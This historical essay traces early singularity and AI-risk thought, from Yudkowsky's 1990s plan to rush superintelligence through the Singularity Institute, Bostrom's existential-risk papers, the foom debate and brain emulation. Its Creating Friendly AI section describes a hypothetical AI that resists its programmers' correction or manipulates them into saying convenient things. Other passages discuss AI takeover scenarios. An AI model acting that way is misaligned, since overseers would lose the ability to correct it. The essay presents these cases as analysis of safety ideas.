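Yudkowsky (1996) announced his essay *Staring Into the Singularity* to the Extropians on 18 November 1996, when he was 17. It included an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" A commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could not find any version of the essay older than one Yudkowsky updated in 2000, but the advice also appears in the announcement, so it dates from 1996. The doubling calculation must date from September 1998 at the latest, because Hanson was quoting it from the essay by then.

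Two weeks after the announcement, someone on the list accused Yudkowsky of worshipping the singularity. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) argued in reply that superintelligences, which he called Powers, would be ethical. People hold most of their goals for the sake of other goals, he wrote. For example, someone might cross the room to get a tissue, and want the tissue to stop an itch. A mind that questioned all its goals would follow each of these chains to its end. Most human chains end in something that evolution or upbringing supplied without justification. The mind would therefore look for a goal that justified itself, and any such goal should apply to every mind.

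Yudkowsky thought that if human lives had objective meaning, the Powers would know it. If they had none, he did not care, ethically speaking, "if we get ground up for spare atoms". He thought this was a good reason not to build in anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, since a rule that interfered with the search for meaning could backfire badly.

In his 2008 memoir *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructs a more elaborate version that he dates to 1997. It runs roughly as follows.

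1. Either life has meaning or it does not.
2. If it does not, every outcome has a value of zero, so it makes no difference what anyone does.
3. People can therefore ignore that possibility and act as if life has meaning.
4. Philosophers have failed for 2,500 years to say what the meaning is, so the problem is probably too hard for humans.
5. A superintelligence could solve it, so people should build one.

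Steps 2 and 3 compare expected values. Let *p* be the probability that anything matters. If something does matter, let *B* be the value of building a superintelligence and *N* the value of not building one. If nothing matters, both choices are worth zero. The expected value of building minus that of not building is therefore *p* × (*B* − *N*). As long as *p* is above zero, its size doesn't affect which choice is better, so Yudkowsky was right that the case where nothing matters can be ignored.

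But the calculation does not show that *B* is larger than *N*, which requires the superintelligence to find out what is right and then do it. The argument leaves out the case in which something does matter but the superintelligence does not care, as with Bostrom's park benches. *N* could then be much larger than *B*, and the same arithmetic would favor not building it.

Yudkowsky soon had a second reason for haste. In *Raised in Technophilia*, another of his memoirs, he recalls a debate from 1997 or 1998 about molecular nanotechnology, machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. Some technophiles claimed that defending against nanotechnological weapons would be easy, citing unbreakable walls of diamond. Yudkowsky pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon. By the end of the debate he had noticed, for the first time, that the survival of intelligent life was at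 stake. He decided to rush AI to get it before nanotechnology instead of rethinking his plans, and he says he had been going to rush it anyway.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed finishing a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He set these dates as deadlines, not forecasts, based on when he thought more destructive technologies might arrive. He saw a race between AI, which he considered the best candidate for creating the singularity, and nanotechnology, which he considered the technology most likely to wipe out humanity.

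Under the plan, volunteers would write a new programming language and a free set of AI tools called Aicore. The tools would first do dull but profitable work, such as finding bugs and making software cheaper to write. Yudkowsky thought that source code was the natural domain of AI, a guess that has proved more accurate than the dates he predicted. Companies would adopt the tools and improve them for their own reasons, and a final project would use the improved technology to build the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers. The seed AI would then enhance itself until it could "decide what to do next".

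He expected opposition, and thought the project should keep copies of its work in several countries and be ready to move to Australia or even China if American legislators made trouble. If a government banned AI research completely, he thought the programmers might have to go underground and exchange code through encrypted messages. He also hoped that politicians, television producers and most of the public would not hear about the singularity too early, but doubted this was possible.

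### The Singularity Institute

*The Plan to Singularity* also proposed a nonprofit Singularity Institute to fund the first prototype and the final project. It would start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff. Yudkowsky expected most of the money to come eventually from Silicon Valley millionaires, because even charities that ask for small donations usually get about 80% of their funding from a few large donors.

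Yudkowsky founded the institute in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided early funding. In a note he later added to the plan, he declared much of it obsolete. The institute no longer intended to work in the open or create an AI industry, and a private team would build the seed AI. The reason he gave was that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources, though in hindsight the change looks like a safety measure.

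The organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and later warned the world about superintelligence, began as an attempt to build it quickly. The evidence for this is strong, because the founder wrote down his purpose before he founded the organisation and had no reason at the time to make it look more or less reckless than it was.

### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

*Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a series of twelve blog posts that includes the memoirs, describes how Yudkowsky came to reject his early views. He wrote it in hindsight and used his younger self as an example of how clever people go wrong. He admits that he does not trust his reconstruction and finds his old writing too painful to reread.

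He now thinks he had treated value as a kind of substance that outcomes contain, so that in a meaningless world every outcome has a value of zero. But if every outcome were worth exactly 100, there would also be no reason to choose one over another, so the zero is irrelevant and only whether some outcomes are better than others matters.

The more serious mistake, which he identifies in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, was to assume that "right" means whatever an argument could compel every possible mind to do. There may be no such argument. A mind acts on a conclusion only if its design connects that conclusion to its actions. The park-bench maximiser could agree with every line of a perfect proof that cruelty is wrong and still carry on making benches, because the wrongness of cruelty doesn't affect the number of benches.

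Yudkowsky came to see this gradually. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he describes himself in 2001 as fighting a rearguard action, giving more and more weight to the other possibility while finding new justifications for the same plan. He says that if he had to pick a moment when the old view broke, it would be when he grasped the general idea of an optimisation process, meaning anything that steers the world towards particular outcomes. Natural selection does this without understanding right and wrong. A superintelligence could do it far better, and it need not understand or care about them either.

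His older texts mostly support this account. *The Plan to Singularity* gives the same reason for haste that he remembers, and the email of December 1996 shows that he believed in ethical superintelligences before the date he gives. But they also show him going further than *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* suggests. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) was "still sure that the Powers will be ethical", but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater. He wrote that the chance of this could be anything from 0% to 90% without much affecting his dedication.

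By September 1998, he already thought superintelligence might kill everyone, but he believed this would be acceptable because the superintelligence would be right. He later abandoned that belief, a change more in moral philosophy than in forecasting. He still expected an intelligence explosion, but now saw it as a reason for alarm.

### *Creating Friendly AI*

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was the first long work to come out of this change, though the change was not yet complete. In it, Yudkowsky asked what design would make a superhuman AI benevolent. He had spent years telling people not to impose goals on an AI, but this was a manual on how to give it good ones.

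Yudkowsky began by warning readers not to imagine an AI as a person in a box. People who gain power often become selfish because evolution favoured ancestors who did. An AI has no such ancestors, so it would resent its makers or want revenge only if its design produced those feelings, and the same is true of kindness. He therefore rejected restraining a hostile mind and tried to work out how to build one that wanted to be friendly.

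In his design, friendliness is the AI's top goal, and the AI values everything else, including its own improvement, only as a means to it. This should keep the goal stable, because the AI will judge any change to its own code by its present goals, and a change that made it less friendly would look like a bad idea.

The same stability is dangerous if the programmers have defined friendliness badly, because the AI would then preserve their mistake. Suppose they define it as making people smile, and later realise that this was wrong. An AI whose only goal was to make people smile would resist the correction, since it would lead to fewer smiles. Yudkowsky's solution was for the AI to treat its stated goal as an uncertain guess about what its programmers had meant. If they said "that was a mistake", the AI should take this as evidence about its true goal.

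This would help only if the AI already had the right idea of what it was guessing about. An AI whose goal was whatever the programmers said, for instance, might make them say something convenient. Yudkowsky had no working system to test any of this on, and he later told readers to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. But the problem of how to build an AI that accepts correction has lasted better than his solution. In 2004 he tried another approach, coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

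### Bostrom on existential risk

Nick Bostrom had already argued in 1998 that intelligence does not bring good values with it, so he did not have to reverse his position as Yudkowsky did. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he considered superintelligence alongside nuclear war, engineered diseases, nanotechnology and other dangers, and asked what they had in common. He defined existential risk to include permanent loss of potential as well as extinction, and sorted the bad outcomes into four types.

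- Bangs are sudden disasters that cause extinction.
- Crunches leave people alive but permanently prevent them from becoming posthuman.
- Shrieks allow some form of posthumanity, but only a narrow part of what would be possible and desirable.
- Whimpers are futures in which a posthuman civilisation arises and gradually loses nearly everything people value.

A badly programmed superintelligence could cause a bang. In Bostrom's example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a computer to do so, killing the person who asked. Uploading, which Bostrom also saw as something to hope for, could cause a shriek. An uploaded person who repeatedly used their intelligence to make themselves smarter might surpass everyone else and arrange the future to suit themselves.

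Bostrom argued that people cannot handle such risks by trial and error, because nobody could learn from the first failure. They would have to anticipate the dangers and pay to prevent them. He thought that no single country would do enough, since it would bear the cost while everyone benefited, including future generations, who cannot pay. He also thought, as a personal judgement rather than a calculation, that it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%.

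The definition owes a good deal to transhumanism. Bostrom published the paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a transhumanist journal where Bostrom (2005) later traced the movement's roots in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. Three of the four types refer to posthumanity, and a crunch counts as a disaster even if billions of people go on living contentedly as they are. Someone with no wish to become posthuman might call that a success. A reader can take bangs very seriously and still ignore crunches altogether.

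### How *Astronomical Waste* favours safety over speed

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered an apparently strong argument for haste. Stars are burning their fuel with nobody there to use the energy. If people could settle other star systems, each century of delay would lose all the lives that energy could have supported in that time. Bostrom estimated the number of lives lost, counting only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

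Bostrom took the supercluster to contain about 10¹³ stars. With very advanced technology, a computer powered by one star might carry out 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating one human mind might take 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds. For readers who doubted that computers could have minds, he repeated the calculation with biological people, assuming that an average star could support 10¹⁰ of them, somewhat more than the Earth's present population.

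| | Digital minds | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | about 10¹⁴ |

The number alive at once equals the number lost per century because the calculation uses a lifespan of about a hundred years. A century has about three billion seconds, so dividing by that and rounding generously gives the last row. Even the biological figure comes to a hundred trillion lives lost per second.

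Bostrom argued that a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible should care more about preventing extinction than about settling space quickly, though such a person might conclude that speed matters most. Galaxies last for billions of years, and anything people do now will probably hasten or delay settlement by only years or decades, whereas extinction would lose the whole future.

Suppose a settled supercluster could support *L* lives per year for *T* years. A delay of *d* years loses *L* × *d* lives. Raising the chance of survival by *r* gains, on average, *r* × *L* × *T* lives. The delay is worthwhile if *d* is less than *r* × *T*. If *T* is a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to ten million years. A ten-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by more than one in a hundred million.

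*Astronomical Waste* depends less on uploading than its most famous number suggests. Digital minds make the future 10¹⁵ times more populous, but they don't affect whether a utilitarian should prefer speed or safety, because they increase the losses from delay and extinction by the same factor, so *L* cancels out. They do matter when preventing extinction is compared with something else, such as curing a disease today. Even then, Bostrom's biological estimate is so large that someone who accepts the rest of the argument hardly needs them.

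The argument for patience depends much more on whether people who might have lived count morally. If they are not harmed by never existing, then extinction is bad mainly because it kills those already alive. Bostrom considered this view too. If present people have no chance of living to see space settlement, extinction would deprive each of them of perhaps forty years of life, which is terrible but comparable to other great problems such as poverty and disease. If they might live long enough to benefit from settlement, they have a strong interest in safety but also in speed, because many of them will die while they wait. Many transhumanists hoped to be among the survivors, so the argument for patience was weaker for them than for an impartial utilitarian.

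The calculation also assumes that delay increases safety. Yudkowsky had wanted to hurry because he thought waiting was dangerous in itself. If, for illustration, the world faced a 0.5% chance each year of destroying itself with nanotechnology, a ten-year delay would lower the chance of survival by nearly five percentage points. It would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from superintelligence by more than that. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2003, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could help people survive nanotechnology, whereas developing nanotechnology first would mean facing both dangers in turn. He concluded that the total risk would probably be lowest if people developed superintelligence with great care, but as soon as possible.

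## The Singularity Summits, LessWrong and the dispute over speed, 2005–2013

By 2005 Yudkowsky saw the intelligence explosion as a reason for alarm, but Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which made the singularity famous that year, was optimistic. It reached many readers who had never heard of the Extropians. Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute later ran a conference together, although they disagreed about what the singularity was.

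### Kurzweil's case

Kurzweil argued from trends. The best known is Moore's law, but LessWrong also lists internet speed, gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans. Kurzweil accepted that every technology eventually reaches its limits, but held that another then takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes, so computing as a whole keeps improving exponentially.

Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a billionfold in thirty. Kurzweil extended his curves to predict that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. He expected the artificial intelligence created in 2045 alone to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

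Reason magazine (2007) explained that AIs do not take over the world in Kurzweil's vision, because people merge with them. Kurzweil imagined tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels that would link neurons to computers. The artificial part of each mind would keep growing until it did nearly all the thinking.

Price trends for computing show when a given amount of computing will be affordable, but not when anyone will know how to program a mind. Kurzweil expected brain scans to supply the design, so his predicted date also depends on neuroscientists understanding what they scan.

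The Singularity Institute cared less about the curves. Michael Anissimov, later its media director, complained that the word "singularity" had lost any useful meaning, according to the blog Futurismic. He sided with the schools that treat superintelligence as "a discrete technological milestone", which matters however fast other technology is moving. People who merge gradually with their machines can adjust as they go, but if a separate machine overtakes everyone, its goals matter far more than when it does so.

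The institute also distrusted predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Kaj Sotala, one of its researchers, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute studied 95 such predictions and found little evidence that experts predicted better than anyone else. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) advised readers to admit that they did not know when it would arrive. The newsletter now carries a warning that an error in the dataset affected the study.

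### The Singularity Summits and Thiel's money

The institute, Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in 2006. It became an annual two-day event with about 25 speakers and an audience of more than 800, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, an archive of the talks.

At the first Summit, Kurzweil asked whether the takeoff would be hard or soft, Bostrom spoke about AI and existential risk, and Yudkowsky spoke about the intelligence explosion. Max More and Eric Drexler, from the older transhumanist circle, also took part. The organisers also invited the environmentalist Bill McKibben, a critic of human enhancement. In 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave a talk called "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try".

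Later programmes moved further from AI. The 2012 Summit included talks on personal genomics, the history of violence and how different people think. *The Singularity Wars*, a 2013 LessWrong post, describes the Summit as off-topic for the institute from the start. It presents the event as mainly publicity, since well-known speakers lent the institute some credibility by appearing, whether or not they shared its views.

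Speaking at a Singularity Summit is weak evidence of influence. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Legg sat on a panel with Yudkowsky. The Summit clearly put them in touch with the institute's circle, but we can't tell from the list of talks what anyone learned there. Even Kurzweil's place on the institute's board meant less than it seemed to. A commenter who had seen the minutes wrote that, because of a misunderstanding, Kurzweil did not know he was a member for most of his time on the board.

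Thiel helped open the first two Summits and spoke at several others. He also gave the institute, a small charity, more than a million dollars over the years. By December 2012, eight other supporters had offered to match donations up to a total of $115,000. One of them, a Google employee called Mihály Barasz, had just spent a week at the institute working on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

### LessWrong as a recruiting ground

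The institute found many of its supporters through *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about clear thinking where Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson began writing in 2006. Yudkowsky posted essays almost daily on probability, biases, physics, morality and AI. Readers call these essays the Sequences. In 2009 he launched LessWrong, where anyone could post.

This was partly a recruitment plan. A commenter on *The Singularity Wars* explained that the institute's writing about future technology had not attracted enough people who could think sensibly about the future. Yudkowsky therefore set out to gather people who cared about good reasoning, and the institute returned to AI once it had them. *The Singularity Wars* had called this work a distraction from AI risk, but conceded that it "did a much better job of bringing in good people". In a 2011 survey of readers, 28% of respondents had followed Yudkowsky and Hanson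 from *Overcoming Bias*, and another 18% had come through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky was publishing online.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who then wrote as Yvain, ran the surveys and published the answers in *Survey Results* (2009), *2011 Survey Results* and *2014 Survey Results*.

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 166 | 1,090 | 1,503 |
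| Median year for the singularity | 2067 | 2080 | 2090 |
| Signed up for cryonics | 3 (1.8%) | 47 (4.3%) | 64 (4.3%) |
| Average chance given that a person frozen today will be revived | 22% | 21% | 22% |
| Average chance given that someone now alive will reach the age of 1,000 | 29% | 24% | 25% |

The surveys did not count self-described transhumanists, but these answers give some idea of how common transhumanist hopes were. Only a few thousand people in the world had arranged to be frozen, so 4.3% is a very high share. Yet in all three years, at least half of those who answered put the chance of revival at 10% or less.

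They also expected the singularity later than Kurzweil did. At least three quarters of those who gave a date in 2011 chose 2050 or later, and the median estimate became 23 years later between 2009 and 2014. In 2011, 26% named a natural or engineered pandemic as the most likely cause of a global catastrophe, while 16.5% named AI.

Among 822 people in the 2011 survey, those with closer ties to LessWrong expected the singularity sooner and were more likely to name AI as the greatest danger. Reading the site may have persuaded them, or people who disagreed may have left. *LessWrong and cryonics*, a statistical analysis, starts from the finding that about a sixth of veteran members had signed up for cryonics and no newcomers had, even though the veterans thought it less likely to work. Veterans may have been more willing to pay for a small chance of success.

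Transhumanist hopes and concern about AI were only weakly linked on LessWrong in 2014. People who thought extreme longevity more likely also tended to rate the institute's mission more highly, but the correlation was 0.29, so one answer accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the other.

All these figures come from volunteers. Of the 1,090 respondents in 2011, 89% were men, and Alexander could confirm that only 519 had ever posted on the site. Nobody drew a random sample of readers, let alone of AI safety researchers, and people who enjoy questions about cryonics may be more likely to finish a survey that includes them.

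### Could one project outgrow the world?

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on *Overcoming Bias* about whether an AI could go "foom", improving itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republishes the posts with a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks a venture capitalist for money. It owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them in secret, round after round, until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

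Hanson thought one real team had come close. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his group could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. The group understood the most powerful invention of the century years before almost anyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it hugely productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these insights usually come from a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

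Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop left out the most important step, because a mouse helps an engineer work but does not improve the engineer's brain. An AI that improved its own design would use its improved mind to make the next improvement. He used "recursivity" to mean how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of the competitor. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea, and did not see why AIs would build up a greater advantage than human teams with good tools.

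Hanson preferred to argue from economic history. By his estimates, the human economy doubled roughly every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years after industry arrived. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first transition and 60 times faster at the second. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson predicted that the whole economy would speed up together, with no single project taking it over.

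Hanson's evidence for this was that recent transitions had left more survivors. Early life seems to have wiped out every rival form of life on Earth, whereas farming and industry spread to people who had not invented them. He thought the main reason was that information now leaked more, partly because competitors shared more standards and could copy each other more easily. By this reasoning, anyone afraid of a single winner should encourage leaks and common standards.

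Yudkowsky agreed that such things mattered, but thought farming and industry were the wrong precedents. He compared AI with the arrival of life and of human brains, each of which had led to a takeover. Neither man had much data, since Hanson's pattern depends on a handful of transitions and Yudkowsky was arguing about a kind of machine nobody had built. The philosopher David Thorstad has since criticised the growth assumptions behind the intelligence explosion.

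They also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson thought it was mostly content, a vast stock of particular facts and skills. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had been typing common-sense knowledge into a computer since 1984. If content matters most, no small team can produce enough of it alone, and AI projects will do better by trading with one another. Yudkowsky thought architecture mattered most. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, yet a fairly small difference in design lets humans build rockets. An AI with a good enough architecture could gather its own content by reading, and one AI's content might be useless to another with a different design.

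Hanson and Yudkowsky can each now cite large language models as evidence for their views. The models need an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson would have expected. But a fairly simple learning procedure extracts the knowledge from that writing, so nobody types it in fact by fact, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Cyc. The procedure also spread, as researchers published it and many companies adopted it.

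LessWrong's readers mostly took Yudkowsky's side. Of the 114 respondents to the 2009 survey who had a view, 85 preferred his version of the singularity and 29 preferred Hanson's. But Yudkowsky had founded the site, and respondents had read somewhat more of his posts than of Hanson's.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to state the disagreement more precisely. He asked how much thinking power a system gains by using its thinking to improve itself, and described three possible answers.

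- **Fizzle.** Each gain costs far more than the last, so returns grow only with the logarithm of the effort. Using base-10 logarithms, a million units of work would buy 6 units of improvement. Adding those 6 to the original million would raise the return to about 6.000003, and the process would be as good as over.
- **Combustion.** AIs join an economy already full of clever people, and growth speeds up gradually. No single AI contributes more than a small fraction of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.
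- **Explosion.** An AI gets large returns quickly by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing more computing power.

His case for an explosion relied partly on evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he inferred that further gains in intelligence had not become vastly harder to find. He admitted that this was "incredibly oversimplified". The comparison is also evidence about natural selection, and engineers may face different obstacles. He also argued that farming, science and computers had all brought benefits without letting people enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make equivalent changes to itself.

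Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, to show that timing matters as much as the size of the returns. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few of the neutrons came later, from the breakdown of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately by fission had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, which the faster reaction would have completed in under a second and a half.

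The same is true of a machine that improves itself. Suppose each improvement makes it 10% more capable, and the first one takes a year. The table shows what happens if each later improvement takes half as long as the one before, or twice as long.

| Improvements made | Capability (start = 1) | Years passed, each taking half as long | Years passed, each taking twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
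| 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.75 | 7 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.94 | 31 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.998 | 1,023 |
| 50 | 117 | just under 2 | about 10¹⁵ |

If each improvement takes half as long as the last, the times form the same kind of series as in Yudkowsky's 1998 calculation. Their total never passes two years, so capability grows without limit until something physical stops it. If each improvement takes twice as long as the last, with gains of the same size, the years add up as 1 + 2 + 4 + …. The machine never stops improving, but it makes only six improvements in its first century and ends it only 77% better than when it began.

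Halving is a generous assumption. If the problems stayed equally hard and the machine became 10% faster with each improvement, each step would take about 91% of the previous time. The total would then be 11 years instead of 2, which is still an explosion. If each problem were also 10% harder than the last, every improvement would take a year and the machine would grow by a steady 10% annually. If difficulty rose faster than that, progress would slow down. Hanson had raised this problem in 1998. Arithmetic can't settle it without evidence about research, which is one reason AI companies now try to measure how much of their research AI does.

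Some steps may also have a minimum duration, as Max More had argued in 1998. The writer Kevin Kelly gave the example of research on extending life, since thinking faster does not make cells grow faster. Anissimov answered that a superintelligence could learn more from each experiment and run many at once. If no improvement could take less than a day, the capability of the machine in the example would never become infinite, but growth of 10% a day would still multiply it more than a trillionfold within a year. If the minimum were a year, because each round needed a new chip factory, its capability would grow by only 10% a year, no faster than a successful company.

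### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

By 2012 there was both a Singularity Institute and a Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded to teach people about fast-moving technologies. The two had little in common except the word "singularity", and Yudkowsky called the university's work "technoyay". On 6 December Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit and the institute's name and web domain. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, said in the announcement that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000 and that the institute would change its name to prevent confusion.

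The sale was part of a wider change of direction. Muehlhauser told supporters in a newsletter that the institute had spent twelve years mainly on "movement-building", through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes, and now had enough of a following to hire researchers. Most of the money from the sale went into a fund for a Friendly AI team. A separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over teaching clear thinking. Yudkowsky had founded the institute to build self-improving AI as quickly as he could, but the same newsletter wrongly said that the institute had argued since its founding that such AI was an existential risk.

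On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. MIRI (2013) cited its market research as well as the agreement with the university. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and had warned that an organisation's work may change. The institute therefore chose a general name, as university departments do, that also suited its move towards technical research. *The Singularity Wars* adds that the new name dropped two unfashionable terms, "singularity" and "artificial intelligence".

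None of these reasons involved giving up the idea of an intelligence explosion. MIRI published Yudkowsky's paper on the subject under its new name later that year, and it told its supporters that its mission was still "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society".

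## Whole brain emulation as a research programme and a safety strategy, 1994–2016

While the Singularity Institute was raising money to hire a few Friendly AI researchers, some people in its circle discussed getting many more by copying trustworthy human brains into computers. The copies would run very fast and work out how to build a safe AI. The idea drew on an economic argument Robin Hanson had made in the Extropians' magazine and on an engineering study from Oxford.

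### Why copying would lower wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) started from the guess that AI is hard. After nine years in AI research, he thought computers might match the brain's raw power long before anyone could program them to think. Whole brain emulation might therefore come first. Hanson compared it to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works.

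An emulation could do the original person's job whether or not it felt anything, and it would be easy to copy. Hanson argued that cheap copying would push wages down almost to the cost of running an emulation.

1. An emulation who works as a contract lawyer makes a copy of herself. The copy has all her training and can start work at once, whereas a human lawyer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate.
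2. The copy needs a computer and power. If lawyers earn more than these cost, she can borrow the money for her hardware, repay the loan and still have something to live on.
3. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so their wages fall.
4. As long as wages stay above the lowest income at which some capable emulation finds life worth living, that emulation keeps making copies.
5. Copying stops when wages reach that income. By then, a large share of all contract lawyers may be copies of one person.

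Suppose an emulation costs $10,000 a year to run, including loan repayments, and lawyers earn $100,000. Most emulations might refuse to make copies who would earn less than $50,000, but wages would still fall if a few accepted $12,000, because copies of those few could fill the whole market. If computers then became cheaper, wages could fall again. A human lawyer who has to pay for food and rent could not compete.

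Lenders would speed this up by seeking capable people content to work hard for little, since their copies would be the most likely to repay. Hanson expected evolution to act on human values again, much faster than before. He thought emulations would keep any rest that paid for itself by making them more productive, so they would not become as poor as possible, but he expected other luxuries to disappear.

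He still thought the change could make almost everyone better off, because total wealth would grow. People who owned a broad mix of shares and property could stop working and get richer. People whose only asset was their ability to work would lose, and Hanson advised politicians to compensate these workers by taxing emulations rather than banning them. He admitted that, if each copy counted as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. He also wanted emulation research to speed up, because computers would keep improving during any delay, making the first emulations cheaper and faster and the shock more sudden.

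The essay is good evidence of how ideas travelled. Hanson thanked Moravec, More, Vinge and Finney for comments, and wrote that many of the discussions behind it took place on the Extropians list. Researchers at Oxford and the Singularity Institute later cited it.

### *The Age of Em* and its critics

Hanson expanded the essay into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes the cities, work and families of emulations in detail. He assumed their economy would double every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger after a year. He based this partly on the pattern of past growth that he had used to argue against Yudkowsky in 2008, and partly on a 3D printer that could make half its own parts in three days. If the other parts took ten times as long, the printer could still copy itself in five weeks.

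The economist Bryan Caplan, a friendly critic, attacked the book in a post for Econlib (2016). He called the growth rate Hanson's "single craziest claim" and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present rate. A printer that copies itself still needs land, raw materials and planning permission, and people, working at human speed, would have to do any essential job that emulations did badly. This objection is strong against monthly doubling but much weaker against the wage argument, which requires only that copies become cheaper than people.

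Caplan also asked why employers would copy ordinary people when they could choose the most "robot-like" humans, who work all the time and never complain. If so, most of what Hanson inferred about emulations from normal human behaviour would be wrong. The cost of labour would fall either way. An owner who kept emulations as slaves would pay only for their computers, and competition among owners would push the price of their work down to about that cost.

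Hanson had argued that emulations would probably leave human property alone, because they would depend on the same laws and banks as their human investors. Caplan replied that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing everything, the chance per human year would be about 40%. That figure assumes roughly a hundred generations a year, each equally likely to revolt, and a legal order that had survived ninety-nine generations might well be safer. But an arrangement that emulations regarded as ancient and stable could still collapse within months of human time.

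The premise that AI is hard has held up worst. In a talk called *The Age of Em*, Hanson said that experienced AI researchers typically told him their fields had come 5 to 10% of the way to human ability in twenty years. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries. By contrast, Saad (2025) writes that AI companies are making impressive progress towards general intelligence, while progress towards detailed emulations of the human brain is modest and successful emulation may be decades away.

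### The Oxford Roadmap

Hanson had left the engineering to others. On 26 and 27 May 2007, the Future of Humanity Institute brought him together in Oxford with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology to discuss what an emulation would require, leaving aside ethics and the philosophy of mind. The meeting led to a technical report by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), *Whole Brain Emulation*, usually called the Roadmap. It is mostly about microscopes, neurons and computers, though it mentions "digital immortality" as one reason to be interested.

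Sandberg and Bostrom argued that to emulate a brain, engineers would need a complete list of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but would not need to understand how the brain produces thought. This assumes that a simulation can ignore everything below some level of detail. A program that imitates an old computer can track the bits and ignore the electric currents that carry them. But in turbulent water, small swirls alter the large ones, so a simulation that leaves out the small swirls goes wrong. If the brain's finer details mattered in this way at every scale engineers could practically simulate, emulation would fail.

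The Roadmap distinguishes eleven levels of detail. The two coarsest treat the mind as information-processing modules or connected brain regions, and the finest includes quantum effects. Only for the other eight did Sandberg and Bostrom estimate how many operations a second a computer would need to run a human emulation in real time, and when such a computer would be available.

| Level | What the simulation adds | Operations per second | $1 million of ordinary computers | Supercomputer estimate |
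|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
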